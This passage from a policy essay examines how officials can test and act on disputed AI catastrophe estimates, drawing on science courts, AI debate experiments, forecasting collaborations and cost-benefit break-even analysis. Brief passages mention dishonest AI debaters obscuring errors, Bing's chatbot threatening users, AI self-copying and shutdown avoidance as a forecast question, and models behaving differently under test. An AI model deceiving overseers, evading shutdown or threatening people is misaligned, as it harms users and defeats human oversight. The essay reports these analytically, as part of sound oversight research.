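Sevier's redesigned court combines the two. Judges who understand scientific methods appoint independent experts, both sides cross-examine them and a jury decides. In his final comparison, 280 participants each read about one of four procedures:

| Procedure | Preference | Perceived accuracy | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's expert, with cross-examination (redesigned court) | 6.05 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
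| Each side hires its own expert | 4.04 | 4.23 | 4.78 |
| Each side picks an expert from the court's list | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.75 |
| Court's expert, without cross-examination | 5.02 | 5.09 | 3.82 |

The redesigned court came first on every measure. However, the accuracy and legitimacy scores in the second and fourth rows, and the spread of the answers, are almost identical to those from the first experiment. Sevier may have reused the earlier answers. If so, he did not assign people at random among all four procedures, which weakens the comparison.

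More importantly, participants never learned a verdict, so the scores measure which court people would trust, not which would be right. The design also depends on finding a neutral expert. Serious specialists' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ more than a hundredfold, so whoever appointed the expert would largely decide the answer. The design would work better on narrower questions, such as whether a company ran its tests properly.

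### Can untrained judges follow the evidence?

Before 1993, many American courts asked only whether scientists in the field generally accepted an expert's method. That year, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court told federal judges to also assess the method's reliability themselves. They may consider whether a test could prove the claim wrong (its falsifiability), how often the method gives wrong answers (its error rate), whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether they accept it.

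Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state trial judges about these criteria. Only about 5% clearly understood falsifiability, and 4% clearly understood error rates. Most understood peer review and general acceptance, which concern how other scientists have treated a claim rather than the claim itself. The checks that non-experts can make on AI risk estimates rely on much the same distinction.

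A criminal trial in England shows how badly an ordinary hearing can go wrong. The prosecution accused Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who she believed had died of natural causes. Sevier recounts that the paediatrician Roy Meadow squared the chance of one sudden infant death, 1 in 8,543, to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is correct only if the deaths are unrelated, but genes or surroundings that contribute to one may well contribute to the other. If a first death made another ten times as likely, the figure would be 1 in 7.3 million. Even that would not be the chance that Clark was innocent, since two murders in one family are also extremely rare.

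The jury convicted Clark. The lawyers, the trial judge and several appeal judges all missed the multiplication error, and she spent more than three years in prison before a court overturned the conviction. Cross-examination was available, but it helps only when someone knows which question to ask. AI risk models often multiply probabilities on the same assumption of independence, and a legislator who chairs a hearing may be no better prepared than that court was.

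The law professor David Faigman has proposed a form of peer review for courts. Such a review might well have helped Clark, since the Royal Statistical Society objected to the figure publicly in 2001, after the jury had convicted her. A hearing on AI risk could borrow the idea by sending each side's calculations to two or three statisticians beforehand and giving their comments to everyone in the room.

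### Debates with a known answer

AI researchers have run more direct tests, because they hope people will one day supervise very capable systems by having them debate each other. In a typical experiment, two debaters who have read a long story argue before a judge who has not. One debater defends the right answer to a question about the story, and the other defends a wrong one.

An early study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), found that people who read arguments for both answers did no better than people who read none. Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% of the time after questioning a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive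 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

These debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. That probably explains much of the success, because real passages that support a false answer are harder to find. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate helped AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but that results were mixed when both had the same information.

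*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already have strong opinions. Participants judged factual claims about Covid-19 with help from AI systems, and their judgments were about 10% more accurate overall after a debate between two systems than after advice from one. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views but only about 5% for sceptics, who most needed to change their minds.

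Debate also works less well when one participant is much more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a much weaker supervisor did better at debate than at the other games tested, but still barely beat guessing. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that an honest opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives rules that let the honest side win without much more work than its opponent. The proof requires that small errors in the parts of an argument don't change its conclusion too much. Long chains of multiplied probabilities, such as those in many AI risk models, often fail that condition.

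All the experiments used questions with known answers. They support holding hearings about facts that somebody can look up, but provide very little evidence about whether a good debate would lead people to the right probability of a catastrophe.

### Taking an AI risk number to a hearing

Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a successful AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid at 0.1%, and a critic puts it at 10%. A legislator who hears only these totals can do little except choose whom to believe. A referee would ask both for their inputs:

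| Input | Company | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Groups capable of trying | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that each one tries in a year | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |

The hearing establishes that the company's 1% came from tests of an older model, and that tests of the current one support 5%. The critic has no source for 10% and accepts 5% too. Both sides also accept a police list of eight capable groups. The company's total is now 8 × 2% × 5%, or 0.8%, and the critic's is 8 × 10% × 5%, or 4%. The totals now differ by a factor of five instead of a hundred, and only because the two sides disagree about how likely the groups are to try. Neither side has shown that its estimate of that likelihood is right, but the legislator now knows what to ask the intelligence services.

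A hearing is much more useful when each claim is worded so that evidence could refute it. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines critics telling a science court that apple juice harms people. To reject that claim, the judges would need evidence that apple juice causes none of the illnesses anyone could think of. "This model could help terrorists" is hard to refute for the same reason. A trial could, however, refute the claim that novices with this model complete a given task more often than novices without it.

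The estimates and reports described in earlier sections contain claims of several kinds:

| Disputed claim | Could a hearing settle it? |
|---|---|
| A hacking benchmark does not test the ability to deceive people | Yes, by reading the tasks |
| Human experts supplied the estimates of uplift | Yes, from the modellers' records |
| "No" in a company's staff survey could mean a 45% chance | Yes, from the questionnaire |
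| Two steps of an attack succeed or fail independently | Partly, by showing whether anyone has evidence for it |
| AI doubles the number of attackers | Rarely, though it could expose a figure with no source |
| AI has a 10% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | No, because there are no past cases |
| A 1% risk is acceptable | No, because this is a value judgment |

Most claims a hearing could settle are about documents, and a company might settle them by letter if it answered honestly. But at a hearing, an opponent who knows the subject can follow an evasive answer with another question. Some evidence about weapons would have to stay private, but the judges could hear it in a closed session and still publish which claims withstood questioning.

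Field advises anyone introducing a new procedure to start with low-stakes cases and fix the procedure's faults before raising the stakes. For AI, a sensible first case might be whether one published benchmark score supports one sentence in a company's risk report, whereas the probability of human extinction would be a very bad first case.

### When worried and sceptical experts work together

Opponents can also work together without a judge to find out why they disagree, which researchers call an adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one after the 2022 tournament failed to bring its two groups closer. The participants were the panel of 22 whose worried and sceptical sides put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%. The institute reports in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that neither side moved much towards the other.

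The participants did better at finding events that would change their minds. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and ought to bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups disagreed more about the distant future than about the coming decade, so a hearing held today could not settle most of their dispute.

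The two groups also disagreed less than it appears from the headline figures. When the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the apparent disagreement was about how soon things might go wrong and what would count as a catastrophe. Mazur's power-line scientists had also found they disagreed less once they wrote their claims down carefully.

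In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), critics and forecasters produced a list much like Mazur's. They included Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject probabilities of AI extinction as a basis for policy, and Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Among other things, they agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, that companies should be more open to audits, and that governments need more expertise of their own. They did not agree on a probability of catastrophe.

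## How should an official act on an estimate that remains doubtful?

An official can question the modellers, commission a review and hold a hearing, and still have only an estimate that the risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. The company will still want to release its model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments still have to choose between these risks.

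### Does a government owe people an explanation?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the accuracy of AI extinction estimates, partly because no forecasting record can confirm them. They also make an argument about legitimacy, which would hold even if an estimate were accurate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because people can decline the bet, but people can't opt out of a law. They think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

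Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A small company that depends on such models would ask why it has to give them up. "The median expert said 3%" is a poor answer if the experts can't explain why it isn't 0.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them privately.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* adds that cost-benefit analysis doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how much weight to give a breach of that principle, or even whether restricting AI would raise or lower the risk. The essay favors policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Its examples include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

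This is a good argument against expensive restrictions based on one unexplained percentage. But releasing a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and could reasonably reject the company's belief that the model is safe. If the government doesn't intervene, it lets the company's belief prevail over theirs.

### Who holds the evidence?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. If governments regulate only proven dangers, a company can gain by not looking for them. Companies also hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Casper and colleagues also quote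 legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use the documents in court.

They also cite the tobacco industry, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". The precedent shows only that some people demand proof in bad faith. There was also far more evidence about smoking by the mid-1960s than about human extinction from AI today.

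Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register large models or report incidents, because these rules produce more evidence.

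Narayanan and Kapoor also support what they call "evidence-seeking policies", so the two sides disagree mostly about restrictions. But Casper and colleagues take the burden of process rules a little too lightly. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an independent risk assessment takes weeks of work by specialists who are already scarce.

In an August 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a writer who is very worried about extinction from AI disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but sympathises with their standards of evidence. Courts exclude rumours even when they are informative, and science is slow to accept claims for similar reasons. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, but scientists took roughly eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. The writer still wouldn't relax the standards for policymaking, because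 doing so would probably lead to vaccine bans and other bad policies rather than careful AI regulation.

The same author thinks these standards have a serious chance of "getting us killed". In 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools made programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to study newer tools, participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, and the experiment broke down. The author hopes that consensus about AI can form much faster than it did about the climate, but even at ten times the speed, it would take eight years.

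### Deciding without a number

An official who refuses to use any estimate still has to allow the release or stop it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that their advice contains an unstated estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates" but don't give the range.

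The reply is right that every choice depends on some view of the risk, but an official can form that view without adopting a published percentage. Someone crossing a road must think the danger is small enough, but needn't know whether it is one in a million or one in ten million.

### What a single percentage can hide

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that officials keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the idea with a six-sided die.

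Suppose you have seen three of the die's six sides, and one has a star and two are blank. One side in six definitely has a star, so your *Belief* in rolling a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Four sides might have a star, because only two are definitely blank, so the *Plausibility* of a star, meaning whatever the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6. If someone asks for a probability, you might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

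Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and

$$\text{probability} = \frac{C}{C + N}.$$

The formula ignores ignorance entirely, so very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability:

| | For (*C*) | Against (*N*) | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
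|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Nearly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 25% |

Both experts would tell a minister that the probability is 25%. If a new study then raised *C* by 0.001, the well-informed expert's probability would rise to 25.1%, while the nearly ignorant expert's would rise to 40%. A minister about to spend billions would want to know how easily new evidence could change the estimate.

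The same numbers can make a disagreement easier to understand. Lohn shows that people who put a catastrophe at 0.1% and people who put it at 25% could have the same Belief in it, 0.0005, and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. An official could then ask the optimists for that evidence instead of asking both groups to argue about the overall estimate.

Nobody can count what remains unknown about AI the way they can count the hidden sides of a die, so an expert who reports 99.6% ignorance is making another guess. Lohn says officials should be as sceptical of these answers as they are of probabilities. Plausibility is also easy to misread, because an event that nobody has any evidence against has a Plausibility of 100%, however far-fetched it is.

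The method has more problems when experts conflict. Suppose one expert says 15% and another says 20%. If they mean that they have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against, combining their figures gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. But they may mean that the other 85% and 80% are evidence against a catastrophe. Multiplying their figures then gives 0.03 (0.15 × 0.2) for agreement that it will happen and 0.68 (0.85 × 0.8) for agreement that it won't. The remaining 0.29 is conflict.

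Two standard rules combine the experts' estimates of 15% and 20% differently because they treat this conflict differently. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles and reached different conclusions, a method closer to averaging gives about 17%.

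Dempster's rule can also give absurd results. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that hackers caused a power cut, and another is 99% sure that a storm did. Each gives the remaining 1% to a software fault. The rule discards every combination on which they disagree, which leaves a software fault as the certain cause. Yager's rule would give a result of almost complete ignorance, which is much more sensible. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their strange results are an important shortcoming. Officials can still ask the two extra questions and read each expert's answers separately.

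### What can a doubtful estimate still do?

Jackson and colleagues argue that the same risk model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. Ranking safeguards is one of the less demanding uses, because the ranking can be right even when the model's estimates are quite wrong. Suppose a rough model attributes 60% of the losses from AI-assisted theft to scam emails and 10% to stolen passwords. Better email filters would prevent half of the email losses, and a new login rule would prevent 80% of the password losses. The filters would then prevent 30% of all losses and the login rule 8%, whatever the total. If the model is right about passwords, the filters remain the better choice unless the true share for emails is below 16%.

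Showing that a company meets a risk threshold takes much more evidence than showing that it exceeds one, because a total that omits scenarios is at best a lower bound. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 1% a year, and an incomplete model gives a total of 0.4%. The company can't claim to be under the limit, because the omitted attacks could easily add 0.6 percentage points. A total of 3% would show that the system is too dangerous, unless the estimates behind it were too high.

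To certify safety, the company would need an upper limit on the risk that is based on cautious assumptions and allows for anything left out of the calculation. Nuclear regulators also require safety margins, so that they depend less on the calculated figure. Jackson and colleagues expect thresholds fixed in advance to need simpler models than exploratory research does, because different people must be able to repeat the calculation.

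Some decisions hardly depend on the estimate. If a policy is worth its cost at both the lowest and the highest credible risk, the government can adopt it without waiting for the experts to agree.

### Where the choice flips

Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom from AI at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower. An official can make better use of such an estimate by comparing it with the probability at which a decision would change.

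In an invented example, an AI-assisted attack would cost a country $1 trillion, and experts put its probability between 0.1% and 10% if the government does nothing. A light policy of outside testing and incident reports would cost $0.1 billion and cut the risk by 20%. A heavy policy, which delays the most capable models for a year, would cost $20 billion and cut the risk by 70%. The more expensive of any two options becomes the better one when the probability exceeds

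$$p^* = \frac{\text{extra cost}}{\text{loss} \times \text{extra reduction in risk}}.$$

For the light policy compared with doing nothing, this is 0.1/(1,000 × 0.2), or 0.05%. Even the most optimistic expert's estimate is twice as high, so the light policy is worth adopting whoever is right. For the heavy policy compared with the light one, the extra cost is $19.9 billion and the extra reduction is 50 percentage points, so the choice flips at 19.9/(1,000 × 0.5), or about 4%. The table gives the cost of each policy plus the expected damage that remains, in billions of dollars:

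| Probability of the attack | Do nothing | Light policy | Heavy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.9 | 20.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 8.1 | 23 |
| 4% | 40 | 32.1 | 32 |
| 10% | 100 | 80.1 | 50 |

The official no longer needs to know the exact risk, only whether it is above or below 4%. The official can leave experts to argue over whether the risk is 0.1% or 2%, although those figures differ twentyfold, but a dispute over whether it is 3% or 5% matters a great deal.

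Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle the choice, because the result depends on which kind of average is used. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, which favours the heavy policy, while the geometric mean is 1%, which favours the light one. It is more useful to ask how much the official trusts each forecast. If one of the two must be right, the heavy policy is better whenever the official gives the 10% forecast more than about a 39% chance of being right.

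The calculation also shows what better evidence would be worth. Suppose the official gives the 10% forecast a 30% chance and therefore chooses the light policy. A study that revealed in time which forecast was right would save about $9 billion on average, because the official could then choose the heavy policy only when the country needed it. No real study would be that conclusive, but even a much weaker one could repay its cost. This supports the process rules that both sides of the dispute accept.

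The other inputs are open to dispute too. If the heavy policy cut the risk by only 30%, it would be the better choice only if the probability were above about 20%, which is higher than the experts' range. If it raised the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect restrictions on AI would, no probability could justify it. An official should therefore question the claimed effect of a policy at least as closely as the estimate of the risk.

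The official also needs an estimate of the risk without the policy. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid. If forecasters expect governments to divert any approaching asteroid, they will put the risk of a collision close to zero. A minister who then cancels the diversion programme because the risk is low has misread the forecast. Some low estimates of AI risk may likewise assume that governments will step in.

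Very large losses make the calculation much less useful. If the attack would cost $1,000 trillion, the heavy policy is the better choice at any probability above 0.004%, which is far below every estimate in the range. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. They are right that a calculation that gives the same answer for every probability should not decide policy, but that is no reason to ignore large, finite losses.

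### Who should have to prove their case?

Suppose nobody can show whether the risk in the example is above or below 4%. If supporters of the heavy policy must prove that the risk is above 4%, they fail and the government chooses the light policy. If the company must prove that the risk is below 4%, the company fails and the government delays the models. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on who has the burden of proof.

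Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but want a stronger justification for it. They would raise the bar further if a policy restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm or bypasses normal government through emergency powers. They recall that American officials once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government later lifted these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example shows that precaution can threaten something valuable, but it is weak evidence that fears about AI are also mistaken.

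The main argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they know more about their models than regulators do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind several proposals and proves that only some kinds of rule can make the approach work fully as intended. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that developers in other high-risk industries commonly have to show that a risk is below an acceptable level, and recommends the same standard for the most advanced AI. Companies also profit from a release, while other people bear much of the risk.

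But proving safety is harder than proving danger. One successful attack shows that a model can help an attacker, but a claim of safety must also cover hostile users and conditions the tests did not include, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains. Even 30,000 tests without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues add that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concedes that nobody can yet build a complete safety argument for models much more advanced than today's. Requiring one would amount to a ban on such models, at least for now, and the people who want that should openly argue for a ban.

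*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets a lower bar, arguing that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautionary measures. This is convincing for research and light precautions. It is less helpful for deciding on burdensome ones, because "precautionary measures" could mean anything from a reporting hotline to a ban.

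It seems fairest to divide the burden of proof between developers and governments. Developers should have to produce the evidence that only they can obtain. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted developers to supply a basic risk model for outsiders to challenge. Governments should have to justify restrictions, with stronger reasons for more expensive ones. If a company could safely test whether its model helps novices carry out an attack but declines to do so, the official can reasonably use the top of the disputed range. In the example, that is 10%, well above the point at which delay becomes the better choice, so the company would face a delay unless it ran the test.
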